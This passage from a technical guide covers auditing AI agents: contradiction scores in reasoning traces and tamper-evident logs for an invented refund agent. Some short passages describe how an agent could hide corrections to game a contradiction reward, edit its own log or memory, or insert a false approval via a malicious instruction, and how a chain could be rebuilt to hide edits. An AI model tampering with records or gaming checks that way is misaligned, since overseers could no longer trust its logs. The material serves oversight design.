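So far the only premises have been the policy and the calendar. The shop could also add its own records, which give the delivery date, the request date and the amount. The results for the original trace, with nothing withdrawn, would then be:

| Premises | Prefix consistency | Minimal sets | Repair size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar and the meaning of "within 30 days" | 4 of 6 | {c1, c2, c5}, {c4, c6} | 2 |
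| The same, plus P2 | 4 of 6 | {c1, c2, c5}, {c3, c6}, {c4, c6} | 2 |
| The same, plus P2 and the shop's records | 1 of 6 | {c2}, {c6} | 2 |

With the records as premises, c2 is false as soon as the agent states it, so prefix consistency falls to 1 of 6. The two remaining minimal sets each contain a single claim, and these claims are the agent's two errors. The number of sets drops from three to two even though the test is stricter, because c6 is now impossible by itself and larger sets that contain it are no longer minimal. Scores calculated with different premises are therefore not comparable.

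The version with the records is clearly the most useful for finding errors, but it measures whether the agent's claims agree with the shop's data, which can be wrong. If the order system returned the wrong delivery date, this version would count a contradiction against an agent that had read the right date from the customer's receipt. The version without the records measures whether the agent's reasoning agrees with itself and the policy. A shop that runs both can tell whether an agent is reasoning badly or working from wrong facts.

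### Logging the result

A bare entry such as "contradiction score: 0.17" would be nearly worthless a year later, since on the refund trace that number could be a contradiction density or a judge's rate after a withdrawal. The entry should contain enough for someone else to repeat the calculation. For the solver-based test, it might look like this:

```
{
  "schema": "shop.contradiction_result/1.0",
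  "trace_id": "T1", "span_id": "3",
  "text_source": "full_reasoning",
  "extractor": "claim-extractor 2.1",
  "claims": [
    {"id": "c2", "text": "request is within the 30 days",
     "about": "order 5512", "valid_at": "2026-04-05",
     "status": "asserted", "step": 2}
  ],
  "premises": ["calendar", "refund_policy 7"],
  "method": "solver", "method_version": "4.8",
  "minimal_sets": [["c1","c2","c5"], ["c3","c6"], ["c4","c6"]],
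  "satisfiable_steps": 4, "total_steps": 6,
  "repair_size": 2,
  "tests_failed": 0, "complete": true,
  "reviewer_finding": null
}
```

The example shows one claim in full, and a real entry would hold all six. The text source matters because finding no contradictions in a provider's summary is weaker evidence than finding none in the full reasoning. The status field separates asserted claims from withdrawn, uncertain and hypothetical ones. Each claim should also link to its source passage, so that an auditor can check whether the agent wrote it.

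The log should record the number of failed tests in a separate field. Şenol and colleagues' program turns a failed test into a neutral label, and Salla and colleagues' system falls back to "unknown" when the solver exceeds its 30-second limit. In a log, both would look like the absence of a contradiction, though either could be a reasonable way to keep a system running. If a test did not finish, the entry should be marked incomplete, and a governor that relies on the score should treat it as missing.

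For a classifier, the entry must also include the order in which the classifier read the two passages, the probabilities it produced and the threshold. For a judge model, the entry must include the same details as the record of a model-based governor. If the shop replaces its classifier in June and the average score doubles, it can run the new classifier on the stored claims from May's traces to find out whether the agent or the test has changed.

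The last field records a human reviewer's finding about a flagged conflict. The reviewer may find that the agent erred, that the extractor misread a sentence, or that the policy contradicts itself. Each finding requires a fix to a different part of the system, and the score alone doesn't show which fix is needed.

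## What contradiction scores do and do not detect

A confirmed contradiction shows that at least one claim in a trace is false, given the premises. The decision that followed may still have been right, and a trace without contradictions can lead to a wrong one. The value of a score therefore depends on how closely contradictions correlate with errors and how reliably the available tests find contradictions.

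### Solver checks and repair

Salla and colleagues wrote 390 case files, each a set of facts and rules, with 2,450 bundles of about five related questions. The files cover relations between things (120), timing (100), policies (80) and situations with missing information (90). For each question, a model had to decide whether the file proves a statement, rules it out or leaves it unknown. A solver tested the answers together after each new one, and the model tried to repair any conflict. The researchers ran eight open-weight models, five of them with every method. For DeepSeek-R1, the results were:

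| Method | Answers correct | Bundles consistent at the end | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

The paper's headline rise in consistency, from 0.56 to 0.94, comes from this one model. The other four models started between 0.46 and 0.55 and ended between 0.88 and 0.92. Accuracy rose by only four or five points in all five models and stayed one point below the accuracy of majority voting, which took 1.6 to 1.8 times as long.

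Some of the gain in consistency follows from the design. When two repair attempts fail, the system drops the conflicting claim and changes the answer to "unknown", which cannot conflict with anything. Across the five models, a check that only fell back to "unknown" raised average consistency from 52% to 84% and accuracy from 77% to 78%. The full repair procedure raised them to 91% and 81%. In the two models with published figures, the share of "unknown" answers changed by no more than one percentage point, so the system did not just abstain more often.

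The paper states that solvers verified all the labels, but it describes solver checks on only 50 of the 390 cases. The other 340 labels depend on the judgment of three annotators, whose agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The solver agreed with the annotators on all 50 cases, but the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. A second table lists DeepSeek-R1's starting accuracy as 68% instead of 80%, and its starting consistency as 62% instead of 56%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Consistency rises sharply in both tables, so the direction of the result seems reliable, but the exact figures are less so.

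### Consistent but wrong, contradictory but right

After repair, 15% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were still wrong, but only 6% of its bundles were inconsistent. If all bundles are the same length, at least 15% of them contain a wrong answer, so at least 9% are consistent but contain at least one wrong answer. The share is that low only if the errors cluster as tightly as possible. If each bundle had five questions and the errors were independent, about half of all bundles would be consistent but contain a wrong answer.

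The consistency check misses many wrong answers. If the file rules a statement out and the model answers that the file proves it, the solver will find the contradiction. But a wrong "unknown" asserts nothing about whether the statement is true, so the check can't detect the error. And if the file leaves a statement open, a model that treats it as proved contradicts nothing in the file. The check detects that error only if it contradicts another of the model's answers.

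The refund agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it misreads the delivery date as 10 March. It writes that the request on 5 April came on day 26 and is therefore in time, that the amount is $240, and that approval is needed. It then asks for approval. Its claims are consistent with one another and with both rules, but the refund would breach P1 because delivery was on 1 March. In another run, the agent writes that the request is in time, then counts 35 days and correctly refuses the refund. This trace contains a contradiction because the agent never withdraws its earlier claim.

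Salimi and colleagues print a real trace that is consistent but wrong. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had to work out who took a signed book in a detective puzzle. It chose a character called Rusty because the thief's note was in a chapter he cared about, and added a motive and an opportunity to match. The right answer was Uncle Ezra. No two statements in the trace conflict, although the paper presents it as an example of an unresolved contradiction. The error is a weak inference, which a consistency test would miss.

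Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, measured inconsistency on simpler material. They asked 12 models to compare every pair in a set, for example which of two US cities lies further east. Each answer becomes an arrow between two items. If the answers are consistent, one can line up the N items so that every arrow points forwards. Otherwise,

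inconsistency = backward arrows ÷ (N(N − 1)/2)

The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first city named would produce arrows both ways for every pair and score 100%. On three sets of 20 items to put in chronological order, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1% to 10%, while models with 7 to 16 billion parameters scored 23% to 84%. The scores are upper bounds because finding the smallest number of backward arrows is computationally hard.

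A model that reversed east and west for every pair would score zero on this measure even though every answer was wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore treat agreement with reality as a separate requirement. The models they tested are more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

### Whether contradictory traces are wrong more often

Şenol and colleagues compared local coherence, the share of consecutive sentences without a detected contradiction, with accuracy for seven models on four sets of questions. The correlation across the 28 combinations was −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.29. Phi-2, a small open-weight model, had the highest coherence (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (42.6%). On yes-or-no questions, its coherence was 0.974 and its accuracy was 52.4%, barely above chance. These are averages for whole models, so they don't show whether a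 given model's contradictory traces are wrong more often than its consistent ones.

Salimi and colleagues examined individual traces from eight newer models and found more unresolved contradictions in incorrect traces, from the first steps onward. This is the best evidence that a contradiction score can help predict errors. Its strength is hard to judge because the researchers rescaled each measure separately and did not systematically test the judge model that counted the contradictions.

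Difficulty may also explain part of the link, since hard problems tend to produce long traces, more contradictions and more wrong answers. On short inputs, Salimi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time with two reasoning steps and 53.1% with eight. Explicit self-correction was also more common in incorrect traces around the midpoint, but this does not show that self-correction causes errors.

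### A keyword measure over many turns

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. Agents built on eight models chose at each of 20 steps whether to wait or eat. The researchers ran the test 84,540 times and analysed 13,780 reasoning traces that agents wrote just before they chose to eat.

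Their contradiction measure is a keyword rule. It flags a trace that contains both a phrase in favour of waiting, such as "should wait", and one in favour of eating, such as "I'll eat". They compared the flags with reasoning density, which is the number of words such as "because", "if" and "but" per 100 words:

| Reasoning density | Traces | Flagged as contradictory | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
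| Lowest quarter | 3,479 | 0.43% | 15 |
| Second quarter | 3,452 | 1.54% | 53 |
| Third quarter | 3,404 | 1.15% | 39 |
| Highest quarter | 3,445 | 1.89% | 65 |

The rate of flagged contradictions is about four times as high in the densest quarter of traces as in the least dense, but it does not rise steadily with density. The rank correlation is 0.040, so density accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in ranks. This correlation is statistically significant because the sample is large enough for even 0.017 to be significant. The rarity of flags also limits the correlation. With about 1.2% of traces flagged, it would reach only about 0.19 even if every flagged trace were denser than every unflagged one. A reviewer who read only the densest quarter would find no flagged contradiction in 98% of those traces.

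The keyword rule also flags sentences that contain no contradiction. "I should wait, but I'll eat" matches both lists, but it coherently describes giving in to temptation. The "but" also raises the density, so the two measures may be linked partly because of how they are defined. Differences between models may also contribute, since Devstral-Small produced about 9% of the traces and nearly a third of the flags. Bogdanov and colleagues scored only agents that gave in, so their results cannot show whether contradictions predict giving in.

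### Where detectors go wrong

A program can find a conflict only if it has extracted every claim involved. Salla and colleagues report an extraction accuracy of about 93%. If errors are independent, a program with that accuracy would extract both claims in a two-claim conflict about 86% of the time, and all three claims in the refund agent's date conflict about 80% of the time. The accuracy figure is uncertain because the paper describes the sample as 25 cases per domain in one place and 40 in another.

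Contradiction scores can be unreliable on reasoning traces because inference classifiers learn largely from pairs of everyday sentences. When Şenol and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on arithmetic problems, it got 90.4% of them right, yet the classifier flagged an average of 32% of consecutive steps as contradictory. The classifier probably mistook successive numbers for rival claims, since nearly a third of the steps in mostly correct calculations are unlikely to conflict. It could make the same mistake when a refund agent counts days. Şenol and colleagues also cite work by Becerra-Monsalve and colleagues in which scores of this kind correlated with human judgments at no more than 0.453.

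**Missing context.** *eTracer* (2026) compares two detectors on 24 naturally occurring contradictions. The detector that used isolated pairs of sentences found one, while the detector that used the surrounding text found 18, including 10 of the 12 that spanned several sentences. With so few cases, the second detector's true detection rate could be from about 53% to 90%.

Detectors differ in whether they tend to miss errors or raise false alarms. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, as a judge of ordinary sentence pairs. Most of its errors were real contradictions or entailments that it labelled neutral. The detector in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) looks for reasoning errors of all kinds. On two samples it found every error, but more than nine in ten of its flags were false. It also flags steps that depend on a suspect step, so its false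 alarms come in clusters. A reviewer can often dismiss a whole cluster by checking the statement that started it.

People also disagree about which statements contradict each other. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses sentence pairs that were each labelled by 100 people. Among pairs for which "contradiction" was the most common label, an average of 62% of people chose it, and no pair was unanimous. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that the collection deliberately favours ambiguous items, so ordinary pairs would probably produce more agreement. An organization should still have two reviewers label some of the same traces to learn how much of a detector's apparent error is disagreement between people.

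A contradiction detector that works well on short traces can be useless on long ones, because it has many more pairs of claims to check. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs. On the refund trace, with 15 pairs, it has about a 14% chance of raising at least one false alarm. On a trace with 100 claims and 4,950 pairs, it will raise about 50 false alarms.

**Summaries.** A detector that reads only a provider's summary of a trace also misses any conflicts the summary leaves out. If the summary preserved half of the conflicts and the detector found 75% of those, the shop would catch 37.5% of the total. The shop could roughly estimate the loss by scoring an open-weight model's full traces, having another model summarise them, scoring the summaries, and comparing the two sets of scores. The provider's summariser might leave out more or fewer conflicts than that model does.

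### Base rates and alerts

In this invented example, the shop's agent makes 10,000 refund proposals, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. A contradiction alert goes off in 60% of the runs with a wrong proposal and 5% of the others.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 120 | 80 |
| Right proposals | 490 | 9,310 |

About 80% of the alerts are false, even though the detector rarely flags a good run. Without an alert, the chance that a proposal is wrong falls from 2% to 0.85%, which is useful but far from enough to clear the proposal.

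The same detector's alerts are more often correct where errors are common. If half of the wrong proposals are among 500 refunds close to the deadline or the $200 limit, the detector will flag 60 wrong proposals and 20 right ones in that group, so 75% of the alerts will be correct. A shop can therefore improve its alerts by choosing where to apply the detector.

### Setting a threshold

To set a threshold, the shop needs runs with known outcomes. Reviewers should check a random sample of past proposals against the order records without seeing the contradiction scores. They should judge whether each proposal was right, since that is what the shop wants to predict. The sample must include runs without an alert, or the shop won't know how many errors the detector misses.

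The shop can then compare thresholds. Take repair size, the fewest claims whose removal restores consistency, and suppose that a missed wrong refund costs $100 and that a reviewer corrects every wrong proposal they see. For the same 10,000 runs, with invented results:

| Alert at a repair size of | Wrong proposals caught | False alerts | Total cost at $5 per review | Total cost at $20 per review |
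|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 120 | 490 | $11,050 | $20,200 |
| 2 or more | 70 | 110 | $13,900 | $16,600 |
| 3 or more | 25 | 15 | $17,700 | $18,300 |
| No alerts | 0 | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 adds 430 reviews and catches 50 more wrong proposals, which saves about $11.60 per extra review. That is worth doing if a review costs $5 but not if it costs $20. If the number of reviewers is fixed, the shop can choose the threshold that fills their time.

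A threshold chosen to suit one batch of runs will usually perform better on that batch than on new ones, so the shop should choose it on part of the labelled sample and test it on the rest. It should choose and test the threshold again when it changes the agent's model, the extractor or the detector. In the marshmallow experiment, flag rates ranged from zero to 4.6% depending on the model, so a threshold that suits one model may be too strict or too lax for another.

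### Four uses of a score

Ranking runs for human review is the least demanding use of the detector, because it works as long as contradictory traces are wrong somewhat more often than others. With the invented rates above, a reviewer with time for 100 runs would find about 20 wrong proposals by checking flagged runs, but only two by checking random ones. The reviewer should still spend some of that time on random runs, because a run in which the agent consistently misreads a delivery date will never reach the top of the list.

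Like the reasoning text, a contradiction score can justify escalating a payment to a person but not releasing one, and it is a poor reason to block a payment outright. It is most useful when the agent's claims conflict in ways that no written rule covers.

A single contradiction score is weak evidence of a fault in the system, but a sudden rise across many runs is worth investigating. The cause may be a new kind of customer request or a broken extractor, so an engineer should read a few flagged traces before changing the agent.

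Comparing two versions of an agent is harder. Both versions need the same tasks, detector and type of reasoning text, and the comparison should account for length, because a version that writes less has fewer chances to contradict itself. The shop would also need about 7,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a small rise in the contradiction rate, from 1% to 1.5%. Even a clear improvement would not show that the new version makes better decisions, because coherence was only weakly related to accuracy across models.

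### Rewarding low scores

A developer might also train an agent to produce fewer contradictions. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* describes one such method, which uses a model's own judgments of whether its steps are consistent as part of the training signal. Such rewards may remove visible self-correction and leave the errors in place, though this concern is an argument rather than a measured effect.

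If the detector does not recognise when an agent withdraws an earlier statement, an agent that corrects its date error scores worse than one that never counts the days and proposes the payment, so training would favour the second agent. An agent could also avoid penalties by writing less, making vaguer claims or adding an excuse that appears to reconcile two statements. If the judge tends to label real contradictions neutral, as Qwen3-4B-Base did, training could favour contradictions worded in ways the judge misses.

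The experiment by Salla and colleagues offers indirect support. Their system directly raised consistency by about 40 points, while accuracy rose by about five. But it repaired answers as the model gave them, without any training, and the researchers did not measure self-correction. The small gain in accuracy is also evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument, since removing contradictions did fix some errors.

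A detector that recognises when an agent withdraws an earlier statement would reduce the incentive to hide corrections, but not the incentive to write less. A safer approach is to reward correct refunds, judged against the order and payment records, and keep the contradiction score out of training. If a developer trains on the score, reviewers should check whether wrong refunds become less common as the score falls, and whether the agent still corrects itself when given a case with a planted error.

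## Storing records and proving they are intact

A logging system needs rules about which records to keep and a way to detect later edits. An engineer recalibrating a contradiction detector needs earlier traces, and an auditor who opens the refund file a year later needs entries that haven't changed since April. But organizations are tempted to discard records to save on storage costs, and anyone who can write to an ordinary database can usually edit the records that remain.

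### How much there is to keep

Suppose a large retailer adopts the refund agent and runs it a million times a day. Each run produces 40 spans of 2 KB and 80 KB of reasoning text:

spans = 1,000,000 × 40 × 2 KB = 80 GB a day

reasoning text = 1,000,000 × 80 KB = 80 GB a day

The total is 160 GB a day, or about 29 TB over 183 days before compression. Two large hard drives would hold one copy. Backups and search indexes take more space, and a monitoring service that charges by volume may be expensive.

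Spans consist mostly of short, fixed fields that investigators search often. Reasoning text is long, people search it less, and it is more likely to contain a customer's details. The retailer can therefore keep metadata (identifiers, times, amounts, outcomes and policy versions) in one store and content (prompts, reasoning and tool results) in another, with tighter access. Each metadata entry then points to its content:

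```
{
  "trace_id": "T1", "span_id": "3",
  "content_ref": "content-store/T1/3",
  "content_sha256": "9f2c...07e1"
}
```

The last field is a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint calculated from the content. SHA-256, a standard method, returns 32 bytes for an input of any size. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. An auditor who retrieves the reasoning text can hash it again and compare the two hashes to confirm that it is the text the entry refers to.

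*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a similar split, in which the log holds only the location of each event's contents. The contents can be stored in a database or compressed files, which keeps the protected part small. If the retailer later deletes the text, the entry and its hash remain.

The software should write the content first and the entry second. If it crashes in between, it leaves content that no entry refers to, which is less harmful than an entry whose content was never saved.

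A hash stored beside its content does little against deliberate editing, because someone who can change both will simply calculate a new one.

### Sampling

Operators reduce volume by keeping only some runs. They can choose at the start of a run or wait until the outcome is known.

| | What it keeps | What an audit may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at the start | A random share of runs | Almost any particular run |
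| Sampling after the outcome | Runs with an error, a delay or another listed feature | Wrong decisions that looked normal |
| Full retention | Everything | Nothing through sampling, but it costs most and exposes the most personal data |

Random sampling suits performance work because runs are interchangeable for this purpose. A 1% sample of the retailer's traffic is 10,000 runs a day. If 5% of all runs are too slow, the sample will usually give a figure between about 4.6% and 5.4%.

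An audit usually concerns one particular run, and a 1% sample has a 1% chance of containing it. If the agent pays 20 wrong refunds in a day, the sample has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing all of them.

Waiting for the outcome before deciding which runs to keep is better, but it only catches problems visible by then. A rule that keeps failed, slow and escalated runs would keep the record of the $240 refund. It would drop the record of a $150 refund that the agent paid at once after misreading the delivery date, because that run had no recorded error, delay or escalation. The customer has no reason to complain, and by the time an accountant notices the payment, the record is gone. The sampler can also decide too early. The reviewer took almost half an hour to refuse the $240 payment, so a sampler that waited one minute would have decided before the refusal.

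Selective sampling also distorts later statistics. If the retailer keeps every escalated run and 1% of the rest, each ordinary run in the log represents a hundred. Every entry should include the sampling rule and the probability that the rule would keep that run.

Some records should never be subject to sampling:

- every proposal of a governed action, including blocked and repeated attempts;
- the governor's decision, with its evidence and policy version;
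- reviewers' answers and overrides;
- dispatch and the final effect;
- changes to policies, waivers, permissions and the logging settings;
- deletions, and periods when logging failed.

These records would take up 14 GB a day, less than 9% of the total, even if every run contained a governed step with seven 2 KB entries. The retailer can instead save money on routine spans and on the reasoning text of runs that proposed nothing consequential, while keeping a random sample of those runs to check what its alerts miss.

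### Hash chains

A hash chain links the entries, so that changing one affects the fingerprints of all that follow. Seck gives this formula for the ledger in Cognitive Core:

hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the text of entry i, ‖ joins two strings, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The software puts each entry's fields in alphabetical order before hashing, because the same fields in another order would give a different fingerprint. An outside verifier has to reproduce these details exactly. Seck's paper gives the starting value as 64 zeros in one place and as a short text label in another. A verifier who chose the wrong one would report the first entry as broken.

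Three entries from the refund case might look like this, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes refund of $240 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Governor escalates under P2 | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Reviewer refuses | b94a | 20d7 |

Now suppose someone changes "escalates" to "allows" in entry 2. Where verification fails depends on how thorough that person is:

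| What the editor changes | Where verification fails |
|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | At entry 2, whose text now gives 5f03 instead of b94a |
| The text and fingerprint of entry 2 | At entry 3, which still refers to b94a |
| All of that, plus both fingerprints in entry 3 | Nowhere |

Cognitive Core has a function that checks the chain and returns the first broken link. It would catch the first two editors but miss the third, who rebuilt the chain from the altered entry onwards so that every link is correct. The rebuilt chain ends in a different hash, say e6c8 instead of 20d7, but this exposes the change only if someone else kept a record of 20d7.

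A computer that hashes 200,000 entries a second could rebuild the chain for half a year of the retailer's spans in about ten hours. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain if someone deletes the refusal.

### Signatures and outside copies

With digital signatures, the holder of a private key signs an entry, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Aegis, for example, signs and chains its records. An intruder who can write to the database but lacks the private key cannot sign a rebuilt chain. The operator, however, has the key and can sign any version of the records.

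How much protection a log needs depends on whom the auditor distrusts. According to Crosby and Wallach, older designs assume an honest logger that an attacker may later take over, and protect the entries written before the takeover. Crosby and Wallach instead treat the logger as untrusted from the start. The older assumption may be enough for a shop worried about hackers, but a customer in a dispute with the shop has reason to prefer the stricter one.

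To satisfy the customer, the latest fingerprint has to leave the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a 2026 proposal for recording agents' communications and approvals, points out that an append-only log run within the operator's domain still requires trust in the operator. The shop could send the fingerprint to its auditor every hour. It could also use a trusted timestamp, in which an outside authority signs the fingerprint together with the time. *NovaFabric* (2026) does this for records of agent runs, while *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) places fingerprints on a blockchain. For a shop with one regular auditor, an hourly email would provide much the same protection.

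How often the shop publishes matters more than the medium it uses. If it publishes at 15:00, it can no longer change the 14:31 refusal without detection. Before then it can, so a shop that publishes once a day has up to a day to alter a record undetected.

### Merkle trees

Checking one refund against a published fingerprint is slow with a hash chain, because the auditor needs every link between the refund's record and the fingerprint. Crosby and Wallach calculate that for a log of 80 million events, about two days of the retailer's spans, a proof for a random event would contain 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB.

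A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs, until one fingerprint, the root, covers everything. With a fourth entry recording that no payment followed, the refund case looks like this (f1 to f4 are the fingerprints of the entries):

```
root = H(n12 ‖ n34)
n12  = H(f1 ‖ f2)        n34 = H(f3 ‖ f4)
```

To prove that the refusal is in the log, the shop gives the auditor entry 3, f4 and n12. The auditor hashes the entry to get f3, combines it with f4 to get n34, combines that with n12, and compares the result with the published root. A proof needs two extra fingerprints for a log of four entries and about 27 for a log of 80 million, because each level of the tree halves the number of fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced proofs of about 3 KB and, in 2009, logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, which is more than the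 retailer's average of about 460 spans a second.

A related proof shows that today's root covers every entry an earlier root covered, without listing them all. If the shop went back to Tuesday's log, removed a payment and continued from there, it could not produce this proof against the root it published on Wednesday. It could still show one version to the tax authority and another to its auditor, so the people who receive roots have to compare what they were given. Certificate Transparency, the public log of certificates that identify secure websites, works on these principles and, according to *Right to History* (2026), protects billions of certificates.

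Crosby and Wallach add a feature that suits P2 especially well. Each point in the tree can also store the largest amount beneath it, and the hashes cover these amounts. Suppose the log has four refunds in order, $80, $240, $150 and $60. The largest refund is $240 in the left pair and $150 in the right. An auditor who asks for every refund over $200 receives the left pair in full and only a stub for the right, and the $150 on the stub proves that the right pair has no refund over $200. The shop can therefore prove that its list contains every large refund in the log, provided that whoever wrote the entries recorded the right amounts.

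These methods work only if someone checks the roots. An operator who knows that nobody will examine a given root can alter the entries behind it without risk. Random checks help, because if auditors examine 5% of roots and the operator has tampered with 60, the chance that they miss all 60 is under 5%.

### The four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade these protections in *Auditable Agents*. They found tamper-evident or cryptographic protection in only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed.

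| Level | Protection | How someone could still change the refund log |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No way to verify entries | Edit the row |
| 1, append-only | The store refuses deletion and reordering, but no cryptography binds the entries | Get round the store's restrictions |
| 2, hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks later links | Rebuild the chain |
| 3, signed | Outsiders can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system | Rebuild and sign again, with the private key |

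The scale is a useful shorthand, but level 3 is not always stronger than level 2. If a system signs entries separately without chaining them, someone can delete a logged refusal and every remaining signature will still be valid. The scale also leaves out who holds the key and whether a fingerprint is stored elsewhere, so an operator that reports its level should report both. A hash chain whose latest fingerprint goes to an auditor every hour is better evidence against a dishonest operator than a signed log that never leaves the operator's servers.

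### What an intact record leaves open

Integrity checks can only detect tampering that happens after an entry is written. If the refund agent falsely writes that the request was in time, the chain preserves that claim like any other entry. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious source can insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can later hide or change it without detection.

An intact log may also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals because it cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain missed them because the log already had missing or false entries when the chain sealed it. For the same reason, publishing a fingerprint does not reveal a refund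 that the shop never logged.

If the operator holds the only copy of the log and has published nothing, a valid chain does not show that the entries are the original ones. An auditor can then report only that the log is internally consistent, not that it is unaltered.

### Keeping the agent out of its own log

An agent with access to files or a command line may be able to change its own records, and it could do so without bad intent. For example, it could delete old logs when asked to free disk space, or follow a malicious instruction in a document to add an entry stating that a manager approved a payment.

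Agents can sometimes write to files they shouldn't be able to change. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw and found a skill (an add-on with instructions for the agent) that told the agent to modify its long-term memory file. They warn that a compromised skill could use this to influence future sessions undetected. An agent that can edit both its memory and its log could remove the evidence of how its behaviour changed.

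It is safest to give the agent no credentials for the log. The gateway that handles its tool calls writes the entries under a separate account, and the store allows new entries but not edits or deletions. The agent's reports about itself still belong in the log, labelled as the agent's statements and placed beside what the gateway observed. If the agent writes "approved by manager" but no approval reached the gateway, the auditor can then see the discrepancy.

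The same separation should apply to the people who run the agent. An engineer who can change the refund policy, approve a waiver and edit the log could do the first two and then delete the record of them.

### When logging fails

Sooner or later the log store will be unavailable while the agent is working. The governor can pause the step until logging resumes, or let it continue without a record.

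Suppose 50,000 of the retailer's daily runs end in a refund and the log store is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about a minute and a half a day. Stopping the agent during outages would delay about 50 refunds a day by a minute or so, while letting it continue would send those payments with no decision record. Continuing would also give an attacker a reason to break the logging first, since the agent would keep paying refunds without recording why.

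An agent that cannot write to its log should stop before making payments or taking other actions that are hard to undo. An unrecorded payment may be impossible to justify later, which is worse than the inconvenience of a delayed refund. The agent can still look up an order, since that changes nothing. It should also act when inaction is dangerous, such as when a machine is overheating and must be shut down, and leave a note of the gap in the log. The policy should settle this for each type of action in advance, because an engineer will be under pressure to keep the service running during an outage.

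A local queue avoids most of the conflict. The gateway writes the entry to its own disk, receives confirmation, lets the step proceed and forwards the entry when the central store is available again. Entries are numbered consecutively, so any lost on the way leave a gap. If the queue fills up or the disk fails, payments stop. Publishing fingerprints can wait longer. *Agent Flight Recorder* does it in the background so that a slow blockchain does not hold up the agent.

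Logging an entry before and after each action also helps during an outage. If writing the entry after the action fails, the payment may already have gone through, and it would be too late to stop it. The gateway should check the payment's status with the processor before it retries, or the customer may be paid twice and receive $480.

### Recovering something when the log is missing

Sometimes only the agents' finished text remains, for example after someone copies it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit execution tracing, a method for identifying which agent wrote each part from a signal planted in advance.

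Each agent has a secret key. As the model generates text, it uses the key to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, in a pattern that shifts with the preceding words. Readers should not notice the pattern, and in tests it did not significantly change accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems. An auditor with a list of the keys can later slide a 64-token window along the text, score it against each key, and look for points where the best-matching agent changes.

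The researchers tested three arrangements of agents, with 484 samples for each arrangement and group size. The method's token accuracy was 81.8% to 86.7%. Two existing watermarking methods, which also plant signals in text, reached about 74% to 84%, and language models given only the text reached less than 33%.

A second experiment tested a harder task, naming the agent responsible for a failure. With complete transcripts, three methods succeeded in about 35% to 54% of cases. When the researchers removed every agent's identity, the success rates fell to between 0% and 4%. Restoring identities from the planted signal raised them to 21.5% to 24.5%, but an investigator who relied on it would still blame the wrong agent about three times in four. The signal helped much less in finding the step where things went wrong, which the methods identified in 4% to 15% of cases with it and 3% to 10% without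 it.

The method also changes the model's token probabilities, so a company that rents its model usually needs the provider's cooperation to use it. The tests were limited to agents assumed to be honest and did not include attempts to remove or forge the signal. Ordinary editing also weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by about five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text.

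Even a perfect result would show only who wrote which words and in what order they appear in the final text. It would not recover a tool call, the governor's decision, the policy version or the time of an approval, and a reviewer's one-word "refused" contains no signal. *Auditable Agents* therefore gives the method no credit for checking policies or repairing altered records. In the refund case, the method would add almost nothing because a single agent wrote all the text. If the log for that case disappeared, the auditor would do better to ask the payment processor whether $240 left the account and to look for the refusal in the chat tool where the reviewer typed it.

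## Privacy, access and legal retention

A tamper-evident log preserves any names, medical details and passwords recorded in it. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), which describes a governance system for business agents, notes that audit logs are designed to resist deletion and are often kept for years. The personal data that a company most needs to control therefore accumulates in the part of the system that is hardest to change.

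### What reasoning text adds to a log

The decision record for the refund case needs an order number, an amount, two dates and a few other facts. Now suppose the customer explained that she was late because she had been in hospital, and that a neighbour had taken in the parcel. The agent's reasoning trace could contain several things for which the decision record has no field:

- personal data copied from the message, such as the hospital stay;
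- an inference about the customer, for example that her earlier orders suggest diabetes;
- a secret, such as an access key that a tool returned with the order;
- a remark about someone else, such as a guess that the neighbour kept the parcel.

The neighbour has no dealings with the shop and no reason to suspect the remark exists, so he is unlikely ever to ask anyone to correct it.

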